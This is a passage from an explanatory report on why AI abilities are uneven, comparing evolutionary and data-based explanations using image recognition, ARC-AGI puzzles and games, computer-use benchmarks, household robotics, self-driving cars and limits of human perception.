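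The narrow range of METR's tasks is a stronger defense of Wei's law than of Greenblatt's claim about agents checking their own work, because the tasks do differ in whether an agent can see its score. The result is therefore some evidence against Greenblatt's claim, although the margins of error are wide enough to allow a moderate effect. The researcher took the result as a moderate reason to believe that no simple, measurable property describes where AI is strong.

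### Where this view and the evolutionary one disagree

The evolutionary explanation and the view based on checking often predict the same thing, so most of the familiar examples can't decide between them:

| Task | Are people good at it? | Is it easy to check? | AI success if evolution decides | AI success if checking decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | No | Yes | Early | Early |
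| Raising a child | Yes | No | Late | Late |
| Simple video games and simulated movement | Yes | Yes | Late | Early |
| Long-range strategy | Probably not | No | Early | Late |

The overlap may not be a coincidence, because people rarely write down how to do things that everyone can do. The skills people are best at may therefore also have the fewest written examples. Erdil's version already includes data as well as evolution, so it is closer to Wei and Karpathy's view.

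Video games support the view that data and checkable answers decide what AI learns. The score is an automatic reward, and a program can restart the game as often as needed. In 2015 Google DeepMind reported that a program had learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. On 29 of them it earned more than 75% of a professional tester's score. But it played each game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the tester practised for about two hours. People learned far faster, as Erdil would expect, and the program made up for it by practising much more.

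The program scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. Checking the score was as easy as in the other games, but the program almost never had a success to learn from.

DeepMind researchers showed in 2017 that simulated humanoid figures could learn to run and clear obstacles from a reward based mainly on how far they moved forward. Falls do no damage in a simulation, so the figures could keep practising. This is another early success at something people do well. However, the figures ran awkwardly, with flailing arms, and the reward hardly measured grace or efficiency. Success in simulation may also fail to carry over to real robots, which have much less data to learn from.

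Much less is known about long-range strategy. The venture capital firm Founder Collective argues that AI will be bad at it for a long time because feedback arrives too late. An investor may wait ten years or more to learn whether an investment was good, and the firm thinks this is why investors learn so little from experience. The firm offers no data. AI has surpassed people at Go, which also requires planning far ahead but produces a clear winner within hours, so planning far ahead is not the whole problem.

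Wei's *What's left for humans?* gives another reason AI might lag in venture capital. Much of the relevant knowledge is private and passes between people who know each other, so AI systems can't learn it from public data. This would protect investors even if they had poor judgement, but the protection might end if they gave AI systems access to what they know.

Greenblatt's impression that judgement improves more slowly than other abilities fits this view, but that impression comes from software and research projects that last weeks or months. Nobody has a good measure of how well AI makes decisions whose results take a decade to appear. The same delay makes it hard to tell how bad people are at these decisions, or to separate skill from luck. Progress could also go unnoticed. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* suggests that ability at hard-to-check tasks may build up for a while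 before it makes models visibly more useful.

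## Whether people keep their lead at easy mental tasks once developers target them

If data and checkable answers determine what AI learns, people should lose their lead at an easy task soon after developers start working on it. If the lead comes from better algorithms that evolution gave people, it should last much longer. A few benchmarks help to compare these predictions because they cover tasks that people do easily and machines once did badly: recognising objects in photographs, solving small visual puzzles and doing everyday work on a computer. AI has closed most of the gap on all of them, but this took anywhere from months to years.

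### Recognising objects in photographs

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes an annual contest that researchers ran from 2010, using 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million photographs. All teams trained their programs on the same images, and the organisers tested the programs on different ones. A program could name five categories for each test image, and its answer counted as wrong only if none of the five was correct.

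The winner's error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the deep neural network AlexNet won. It fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the contest.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reported a 5.1% error rate on the same task for one human annotator, who had practised on other images and could see 13 example photographs of each category on the screen. A second annotator got 12.0% wrong. In February 2015, less than three years after AlexNet, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported the first published error rate below 5.1%.

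Before that, the first annotator had narrowly beaten GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, but the two mostly failed on different images. The published rates imply that the annotator missed about 76 of 1,500 images and GoogLeNet about 102, with only 30 missed by both. On the 204 images that both annotators labelled, human error falls to 2.4% if an image counts as right when either annotator got it right, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet.

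The contest measured only part of what people do easily when they look at a photograph. Most human errors came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category existed, so the score depended partly on remembering 1,000 category names. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warns that its result doesn't mean machines are better than people at recognising objects in general.

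The test labels were also unreliable. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found that about 12% of the labels in one widely used set of ImageNet test images were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several categories. Correcting the labels raised the accuracy of models trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2%, and that of general models that handle both text and images by 5% to 6%. The ImageNet models had probably learned some of the labeling errors, which raised their original scores without making them better at recognizing objects.

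### Puzzles that people solve and machines did not

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a test made up of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to colour in the area inside every closed outline. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests.

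The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that most approaches stayed below 20% until 2024. The top contest score that year was 55.5%. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, did much better than earlier language models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026. That is far above the human mean of 64.2% that Morris and colleagues used for the jaggedness index, although some people presumably score just as high.

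ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but rules that combine several steps or give shapes a meaning. For example, a small key in the corner of the grid might assign one colour to shapes with one hole and another to shapes with two. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only those that at least two people had solved. ARC Prize (2025) described the design as "easy for humans, hard for AI" and reported that language models without a separate reasoning stage scored 0%.

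OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited this as part of the evidence that human-level AI was not close, and recommended the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as the best measure of progress. Fourteen months after o3's result, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5%.

Some of this progress may have come from training on very similar puzzles. The foundation keeps its test puzzles private, but a developer can have a model generate millions of puzzles like the public ones, try to solve them, and train on the solutions that a program confirms are correct. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly translated numbers into ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. The model must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training, though this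 doesn't show how much that raised its score.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) describes the game BP35, in which gravity can pull the player upwards and clicking on a green support removes it. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

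The score measures how few actions a player needs. If a typical successful human player finishes a level in h actions and the AI system needs a, its score for the level is:

S = (h / a)²

A cap limits the score on levels that the system finishes in far fewer actions than people do. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human player gets 25% for the level, and one that doesn't finish it gets nothing. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a system that finishes only the first level, in as many actions as the human player, earns 1/15 of the points, or 6.7%.

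When the benchmark was released, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%, about what a system would score by finishing only the first level of one in every 13 games at human speed. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% later that month, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* had said in July that if the trend continued, the benchmark would be close to solved by the end of the year.

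The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, which means at least two people finished each one. About ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation dropped or revised it if fewer than two succeeded. A game that only one person in five can finish would pass this test 62% of the time.

Typical players are much less successful. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, where 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten players who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished BP35. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. The private games, which count for the official scores, are harder.

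### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game and controls how much of its earlier actions and reasoning the model can see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

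OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and summarising old turns instead of deleting them. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text as before. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that the official scores use the same setup for every developer to keep the comparison fair.

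ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both approaches. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, and its best score was 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning from turn to turn and received OpenAI's summaries of old turns, and it scored 99.9%. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% with the Standard harness. Astra's lower scores with the Standard harness were therefore probably due mostly to a lack of memory.

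The Provider Adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, who also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. But the Standard figure is the right one for measuring progress since March. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the other harness.

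The low scores at release may also have made the human lead look larger than it was. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness that let a model search its own history with code. On one version of a game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and zero without it. But on BP35, which the researchers had not used to develop the harness, the model scored zero with or without it.

Astra also learned from little play. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage, since an AI system might need far more exploration to solve the same game. DeepMind's Atari program, for example, had needed far more practice than its human tester. But Astra had already trained on far more text than anyone could read, so its advantage in a new game doesn't show that it learns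 more efficiently over its whole history.

Later results are slightly higher. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter in results from December. In the annual contest, the best entries scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, and the winning programs can run offline.

### What the solutions cost

Human testers tried about nine games in a 90-minute session and received $115, plus $5 for each game they finished. Dividing Astra's total bill by the 55 games in its test gives a roughly comparable cost per game. The human figure for ARC-AGI-2 below assumes the same hourly pay.

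| Test | Solver | Cost per puzzle or game tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | A person, about 5 minutes | $6.40 | At least two people solved every puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Poetiq, December 2025 | Under $8 | 75% of the public puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-3 | A person | $12.78 before bonuses | 42% of attempts on the public games |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | $475 | Score of 62.7% |
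| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | $342 | Score of 99.9% |

AI systems stopped being expensive to run on ARC-AGI-2 fairly quickly. By December 2025, a system that the AI startup Poetiq built on GPT-5.2 cost close to what a person would, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). The Algorithmic Bridge described GPT-5.6's cost per puzzle as negligible.

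On ARC-AGI-3, Astra still costs much more than a person. Human pay comes to about $35 per finished game on the public set, including the bonus and pay for failed attempts. Even Astra's cheaper score cost about ten times that, though the real ratio is probably somewhat lower because people would fail more often on the private games. Other systems have been cheaper on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one that scored 100% in July for $2,986, or about $119 per game, but its developers reported the result themselves, and anyone can study those games in advance.

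The difference in computation may be much larger than the difference in price. Erdil estimates that one H100 chip is roughly as fast as a human brain. If an H100 costs $3 an hour and OpenAI's whole price went to chips, $342 would buy 114 hours. Successful human players took a median of 8.1 minutes, so Astra would have used more than 800 times as much computation as a person, though less if a large part of the price is profit. People are also paid mostly for their time. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a brain needs for one game costs less than a tenth of a cent.

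People still solve these games with far less computation than AI systems do, as Erdil would expect if the brain has better algorithms. But price matters more to a company deciding whether to automate a task, and on ARC-AGI-2 the price of using AI fell to the human level or below in little more than a year.

### Everyday computer use

The original OSWorld has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as web browsers, spreadsheets and email. After an agent finishes, a program checks whether the computer is in the right final state. According to Steel.dev, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best AI system 12.24% when researchers introduced the benchmark in 2024. Systems-analysis.ru lists the main causes of failure as inaccurate clicking, too little knowledge of how the programs work, weak planning and trouble recovering from mistakes.

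Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, completed 41.4% of the tasks on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. GPT-5.4 reached 75.0%, according to LLM Stats' *OSWorld-Verified*, and Claude Opus 4.8 has since reached 83.5%. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max leads Steel.dev's ranking, based on an August 2026 score that Alibaba measured itself.

These scores are above the human figure of 72.36%, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the test. In July 2025 OSWorld's developers, XLANG Lab, fixed more than 300 problems, including ambiguous instructions, websites that had changed and unreliable checks. People would probably do better on the corrected tasks too, so the newest agents may be only about as good as people, or still slightly worse. On the much longer tasks of *OSWorld 2.0*, even the best agents fail most of the time.

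### Neglect, methods and new tests

One explanation for these results is that people led mainly because few developers had tried to train AI for such tasks. OSWorld fits this explanation quite well, since agents' scores rose from 12% to over 80% in a little more than two years, while AI companies were building agents that operate computers. The early history of ARC-AGI-1 doesn't fit. Hundreds of teams worked on it from 2020, and contests in 2022 and 2023 each offered $100,000 in prizes, yet scores hardly moved. Scores rose after the arrival of models that reason at length and programs that keep learning while they solve a puzzle. Image recognition also had to wait for faster chips. In both cases people kept their lead for years despite serious efforts by developers, and lost it soon after a suitable method appeared.

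A program can check the answers to all of these tests, so AI systems' success on them supports Wei and Karpathy's view but does little to test it. The foundation holds much the same view. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate a domain if they know enough about it and get exact feedback on their answers. ARC Prize does not consider Astra's result proof of human-level AI, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which make them closed domains in Narayanan's terms.

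The results are harder to reconcile with the evolutionary view. The ARC games rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, a basic understanding of objects, space, physical forces and creatures that pursue goals. Much of this knowledge probably evolved very long ago, so on that view people should have kept their lead for a long time. But the designers deliberately left out most of the work of seeing and moving, the skills for which Moravec and Erdil make their strongest claims. The games pause until the player acts, and the models receive each frame as text, with a symbol for the colour of each cell.

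Benchmark designers have so far always found new tasks that people can do and AI can't. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that the foundation plans a fourth and a fifth version, and would conclude that AI has reached human level when it can no longer find such tasks. But finding one is weak evidence of a general human advantage, because the designers search for tasks that AI fails and discard the rest. Narayanan attributes Moravec's paradox to the same kind of selection.

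How hard the new tests are for people is more informative. People took about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, about five minutes on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and about eight minutes on a successful attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game. They solved nearly two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles on average, but most human attempts at the public ARC-AGI-3 games failed. Short, easy puzzles that AI fails have become harder to find, though this may not be true of other kinds of tasks.

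Liu and colleagues suggest what the next tests might look like. They recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played, and compared 144 successful games with the records of AI agents. People gave rough descriptions of a rule, such as that an enemy follows the player, in 50.0% of these games, while agents did so in 14.3% of their successful games. The agents often noted exact positions and distances instead. Some of this difference may come from comparing speech with written logs.

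People and agents both relied on familiar ideas. One person compared an object to a pipe in a Mario game, and an agent recognised a version of peg solitaire. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend games that contradict players' expectations and require them to gather evidence over a longer time. Such games might well defeat current agents, but they would also lose much of what makes the current games easy for people.

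## Whether physical skill and driving still favour people

A robot clearing a table has to see, move and touch things, which the ARC games hardly require. In late 2026 people are still better than robots at such tasks, mainly because they are faster, more reliable and cope better with unfamiliar places. But in 2025 one roboticist picked a set of household tasks that seemed just out of robots' reach, and robots can already do most of them at least some of the time.

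### Why handling objects is hard

Many robots that handle household objects learn from demonstrations. Benjie Holson describes the usual method in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025). A person steers the robot through the same 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, often by moving a matching copy of it, and a neural network then learns to imitate the recordings. The robot can only learn what the recordings contain, and Holson thought they left out a lot. The operator can't feel how hard the robot's wrist is pushing and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. The robot also has no useful sense of touch. Judging from videos, Holson guessed that robots were accurate to within 1 to 3 centimetres.

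Folding a towel is easier for a robot than opening a door. The robot can pinch and lift the cloth, its cameras show whether the grip is holding, and an error of a centimetre does no harm. To open a door, it has to grip and twist the handle firmly, then pull along the arc of the door's swing so that its hand doesn't slip off. Using a key requires both precision and force.

Soft materials are also hard for robots to handle because their shapes have no short description. Six numbers are enough to give a wooden block's position and orientation, but a crumpled towel needs far more, and a robot hardly ever encounters the same towel in the same shape twice. Homes vary too, in their lighting, furniture and door handles.

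Small errors also build up over a sequence of movements. A slip can leave the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next movement is more likely to be wrong as well. Suppose a robot goes wrong with probability ε at each movement and never recovers. In a task of T movements, the expected number of wasted movements is roughly:

εT² / 2

This holds as long as εT is small. If ε is 0.1%, the robot wastes about 5 movements in a 100-movement task and about 19 in a 200-movement task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the waste. People avoid most of this waste because they notice slips and correct them.

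A sprint or a backflip involves far fewer unknowns than clearing a table. Fung reports that at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. The track is flat, and the engineers know the robot's body precisely and can have it practise the same movements in simulation as often as they like. *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025) quotes Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics startup Skild AI, as saying that when his company's robot skips down a pavement, "apart from the ground, the robot is not interacting with anything". He explained that a person picking up a bottle keeps correcting the movement by sight. A table that needs clearing may hold a dozen objects of unknown weight, some of them full, greasy or fragile.

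### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 Holson challenged roboticists to get robots to do 15 household tasks. A robot could take up to ten times as long as he did, and its makers had to send him an uncut video of it working on its own. He expected it to take a year to a year and a half for robots to manage the hardest tasks. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the startup Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months.

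The company describes its own work in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company used a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model was based on π0.6, which had already been trained on a wide range of robot tasks. Staff recorded new demonstrations, less than nine hours' worth for most tasks, and trained the model further on them.

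| Category | Hardest task the robot managed | What remained undone |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Going through a self-closing door with a lever handle | The easier version, in which the door opens away from the robot |
| Laundry | Turning a sock inside out | Hanging up a dress shirt, because the gripper doesn't fit inside the sleeve |
| Tools | Unlocking a door with a key | Doing so with one hand, starting with the keys in the palm |
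| Fingertips | Using a dog-waste bag | Peeling an orange without a tool |
| Wet work | Washing a greasy pan | None |

On average, the robot succeeded 52% of the time and completed 72% of a task. Physical Intelligence tested its own system, and it admits that the results are often inconsistent. Holson's rules award a medal for a single success. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in four attempts, so a medal shows that a robot can do a task, but not that it can do it reliably.

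Some of Holson's readers complained that the robots waved the sponge around without really cleaning, so his second round, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, includes a task in which a robot must wipe up spilled ketchup without leaving any residue. In another task, a robot has 46 minutes to put a cover on a duvet.

The first round showed that Holson had overestimated one obstacle. He thought turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but the company's robots have none. Cameras on the wrists show the rubber fingers bending and the knife crushing the bread, and the network learned to estimate force from those images. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and a simple gripper could do.

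### Unfamiliar places

Holson also warned that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. In a 2026 survey, Epoch AI calls this the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations show robots trained for one task in one setting.

Robots can score highly on familiar tasks. *RxBrain* (2026) reports its developers' results from 100 real trials of each of three tasks for which they had training data: 97% success at setting a table, 95% at folding and storing glasses, and 68% at picking up rubbish. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports much lower scores for five general robot models, tested without further training on tasks that need common sense. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task, and models with quite different designs tended to fail in the same ways.

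Longer household jobs are hard even for models that developers have prepared for them. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) analyses the winner of a 2025 contest with 50 simulated tasks, such as tidying and cooking. Full successes were so rare that the analysis relies mainly on partial credit. In *From Foundation to Application* (2026), two models did worse on a refrigerator task when the objects were new and the robot started from a different position.

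The five models in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* did not include the best one available. In April 2026 Physical Intelligence announced π0.7, a successor to π0.6. *π0.7* (2026) reports "the first signs" that the model can recombine skills it already has, for example to use kitchen appliances it has not encountered before. The model could also fold laundry with a type of robot for which the company had no folding data. These results also come from the company's own tests.

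### Speed and reliability

Arkhangelskiy's *PhAIL* (2026), from the robotics software company Positronic Robotics, is one of the more careful comparisons with people. It tests four robot models from other developers on the same arm, which moves wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. All four models trained on the same 13 hours of demonstrations. A scheduler chose which model ran next, and the operator, who could stop the arm in an emergency, didn't know which model was running.

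The main measure combines speed with reliability. If F(t) is the share of items that the arm has placed within t seconds, the average time is:

average time = ∫₀²⁴⁰ (1 − F(t)) dt

An item that the arm loses or never places counts as 240 seconds. The human figure comes from people who steered the same arm by remote control.

| Who or what controls the arm | Average time per item | Runs that ended in a safety stop |
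|---|---|---|
| A person | 10.5 seconds | Not given |
| GR00T N1.6 (Nvidia) | 77.2 seconds | 4.2% |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 77.7 seconds | 4.2% |
| ACT | 100.9 seconds | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA (Hugging Face) | 165.8 seconds | 18.6% |

The best models were about seven times slower than a person using the same equipment. Arkhangelskiy did not tune the training for each model, so better results are probably possible. Although the task is a single kind of movement with four familiar objects, just swapping the positions of the camera and a bin changed GR00T's completion rate by 22 percentage points. *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), an event page by the benchmark's makers, reports an average of about four minutes between human assists, which would mean about 120 assists in an eight-hour shift.

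Robots are slow partly because of how people teach them. Steering a robot by hand is slower than doing the task oneself, and the network trained on those movements copies the pace. *Flash ALOHA* (2026) reports that playing the learned movements back at double speed made the arms jerk and the success rates drop sharply. The operator also couldn't catch a moving object through the robot, so a toss and catch couldn't be recorded by steering.

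For household use, slowness may not matter much. Epoch AI estimates that robots are usually 3 to 10 times slower than people, but notes that a robot can work 20 hours a day, or while its owner is out. Frequent failures are a bigger problem. A home robot that did 50 small tasks a day with a 99% success rate would leave something spilled, broken or undone every other day on average.

### General AI models at the controls

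The specialist robot models may not be the best guide to what AI can do. In November 2026, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple reported in *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* that general AI models can control a robot arm more reliably than they can. The researchers connected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to an arm with a two-finger gripper and three cameras. They gave it no demonstrations or ready-made routines for grasping or placing. The model looks at the images, writes code to move the arm, looks at the result and tries again.

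On 12 tasks with nine trials each, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials. Two specialist models with the same gripper, FLUX 3 Action and π0.5, succeeded in 49 and 30. The tasks included nesting cups, pouring cubes onto a plate and moving every tool except the hammer into a bin. In one task, an upturned bowl was too wide to grasp, so Opus 5.5 slid a plate against the bin the bowl stood on, then pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate.

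Part of the gap comes from the rules of the test. Opus 5.5 could restart the arm after a collision tripped its safety mechanism, while such a collision ended a specialist's trial. Without restarts, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 94 trials and was still far ahead. The tasks also suit a model that is good at reasoning, and none of them involved cloth, a key or a greasy pan.

All three systems put a cube and a banana in a bowl every time, but the two specialists took 26 and 30 seconds, while Opus 5.5 took 182. The arm spent 138 of those seconds waiting for the model's output. Bagherieh and colleagues concede that the method is not yet practical.

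AI systems' physical skill is improving quickly, though. On 120 simulated tasks with the same software, Opus 4.5 succeeded 35.2% of the time, and Opus 5.5, released less than a year later, succeeded 82.8% of the time. Neither model had any practice on these tasks. If this continues, physical skill may partly follow the progress of general models, which has been much faster than progress in robotics.

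### Driving

Driving also depends on sight and quick reactions, but a machine doesn't need hands to do it. A computer can easily operate the steering wheel and pedals, and the aim is to avoid contact with other objects. If physical skills were hard for machines only because of contact, self-driving cars should have arrived quickly.

Self-driving cars have developed slowly. Alphabet's self-driving company, Waymo, began as a Google project that was testing cars on public roads in 2009. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and Holson told Scientific American that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. Tesla's driver-assistance system has also improved slowly by AI standards. METR estimated that its performance doubled about every 20 months, compared with about three months for contest mathematics.

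On September 1, 2026, Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver, which brought it to 13 American metropolitan areas, according to Herger (2026) in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator's data cited by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Hubbard adds that the cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

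The best-known comparison of driverless cars with human drivers comes from Waymo. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company reported on 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities. The cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the estimate for human drivers in the same areas, which was based on police reports. Waymo paid for the work and chose where its cars drove, but it has to report crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check the count.

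Deaths are too rare for such a comparison. In the United States, one person dies for about every 80 million miles of driving. If driverless cars were exactly as dangerous, the chance of no deaths in m million miles would be:

P = e^(−m/80)

If self-driving cars were only as safe as the average driver, they would have a 5% chance of driving 240 million miles without a death. Researchers would therefore need to see about that many miles without a death before they could be 95% confident that the cars were safer than average. The average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so a car that beats it may still be worse than a careful, sober driver.

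These results also apply only where Waymo operates. The company maps each area in detail before opening there, and the country has nearly 400 metropolitan areas. A person who learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a car in rural Montana and manage fairly well without a detailed map of the roads. Computers probably now drive better than the average person in the mapped parts of some cities, but people are still much better at driving on unfamiliar roads.

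### Why robots have lagged

Physical Intelligence attributes Moravec's paradox to both evolution and a lack of data. To test how much robot data matters, the company trained an ordinary vision-language model on its Robot Olympics demonstrations without first training it on robot tasks. The model never completed a task and got only 9% of the way through on average. The company concludes that large amounts of robot data are essential.

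Apple's results complicate this, because Opus 5.5 did well without any demonstrations. Both findings can be true if data from robots matters most for delicate, continuous movements, and reasoning matters most for deciding what to grasp and what to do when a grasp fails. More data helps, but Holson estimates that each step towards working in new settings takes about ten times as much. If nine hours are enough for one kitchen, three such steps would take 9,000 hours.

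*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements, roughly as long as an 18-year-old has been awake. The model succeeded on 57.4% of tasks in a simulated household benchmark. This was a record, but it is presumably far below what an 18-year-old would manage in a real kitchen. The result fits Erdil's view that the brain learns more from the same amount of experience than AI does. The comparison is loose, because a person's experience includes touch and the freedom to experiment, and because training on a real robot may not carry over fully to a simulation.

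Hardware explains only part of people's advantage over robots. In the bin-picking test, people using the same arm, gripper and cameras as the best models were about seven times faster. Arkhangelskiy also mentions a human pace of about 2.7 seconds per item, presumably for someone using their own hands. If so, the equipment slows a person down about fourfold, and having a model control it instead of a person slows the work about another sevenfold. But hardware does rule out some tasks, such as reaching into a sleeve, and the high price of robots limits how many can be used to collect data.

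Low investment is a weak explanation too, since self-driving cars took well over a decade despite many billions of dollars. But the Robot Olympics suggest that some tasks had remained out of robots' reach mainly because nobody had tried to automate them, since Physical Intelligence did most of them without a dedicated research project. The company has raised more than $1 billion, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*.

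Driving best fits the explanation that people demand more of machines that can injure someone. A text model can be useful even if it makes a mistake every few pages, but a car that makes a serious mistake every few hours is not. That higher standard explains much of the delay between the first test drives and a commercial service, but it doesn't explain why robots fail half the time in their makers' own laboratories, where mistakes such as dropping a sock harm nobody.

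Several observations would help to tell the explanations apart:

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved skill | Beginners master an unfamiliar robot arm in far fewer hours of practice than a model needs | A model learns as much as they do from the same practice |
| Scarce data | Success in unfamiliar homes keeps rising as developers add recordings | Success levels off well below that of people |
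| Hardware | People also do badly when they have to work through the robot | People do well through the same robot |
| Low investment | Well-funded teams quickly master tasks that others had ignored | Tasks remain unsolved after years of well-funded work |
| Demand for reliability | Robots do well in trials but stay out of homes | Robots fail even where mistakes are harmless |

The test of evolved skill has a flaw, because even a beginner has spent a lifetime handling objects. A fairer test would start with a model already trained on about as many hours of varied physical experience as the person has had. Developers could begin to run this test with datasets like Xiaomi's. If the model still needed much more practice than the person, a lack of data would poorly explain the difference, and the evidence that the brain has better algorithms would be considerably stronger.

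## Whether human ability is near a limit that AI cannot pass

If people already perform close to the limit of what is possible on a task, more data and better training can bring AI level with them but not far ahead. Newman thinks people are not the best possible at anything, so he would expect few such tasks. Narayanan expects many, and two of his examples, forecasting world events and persuasion, received serious tests in 2026.

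### Measuring the distance to the ceiling

For some perceptual tasks, researchers can calculate the best possible performance and compare people with it. This is the performance of an ideal observer, an imaginary observer that uses all the information in a stimulus.

Light comes in indivisible units called photons, so no detector can respond to less than one. In *Energy, Quanta, and Vision* (1942), Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne found that people in the dark could usually see a flash when 54 to 148 photons reached the eye. They estimated that the light-sensitive cells absorbed only 5 to 14 of these, spread over about 500 cells, so hardly any cell absorbed two. A cell must therefore be able to respond to one photon, which is the physical limit. The eye as a whole falls well short of that limit because its light-sensitive cells absorb only about a tenth of the light that reaches it.

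Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, studied how people combine sight and touch. People judged the height of a ridge, about 55 millimetres high, by looking, by feeling it, or both. If σₛ is the uncertainty of sight and σₜ that of touch, the lowest possible uncertainty from using both is:

σ = √( σₛ²σₜ² / (σₛ² + σₜ²) )

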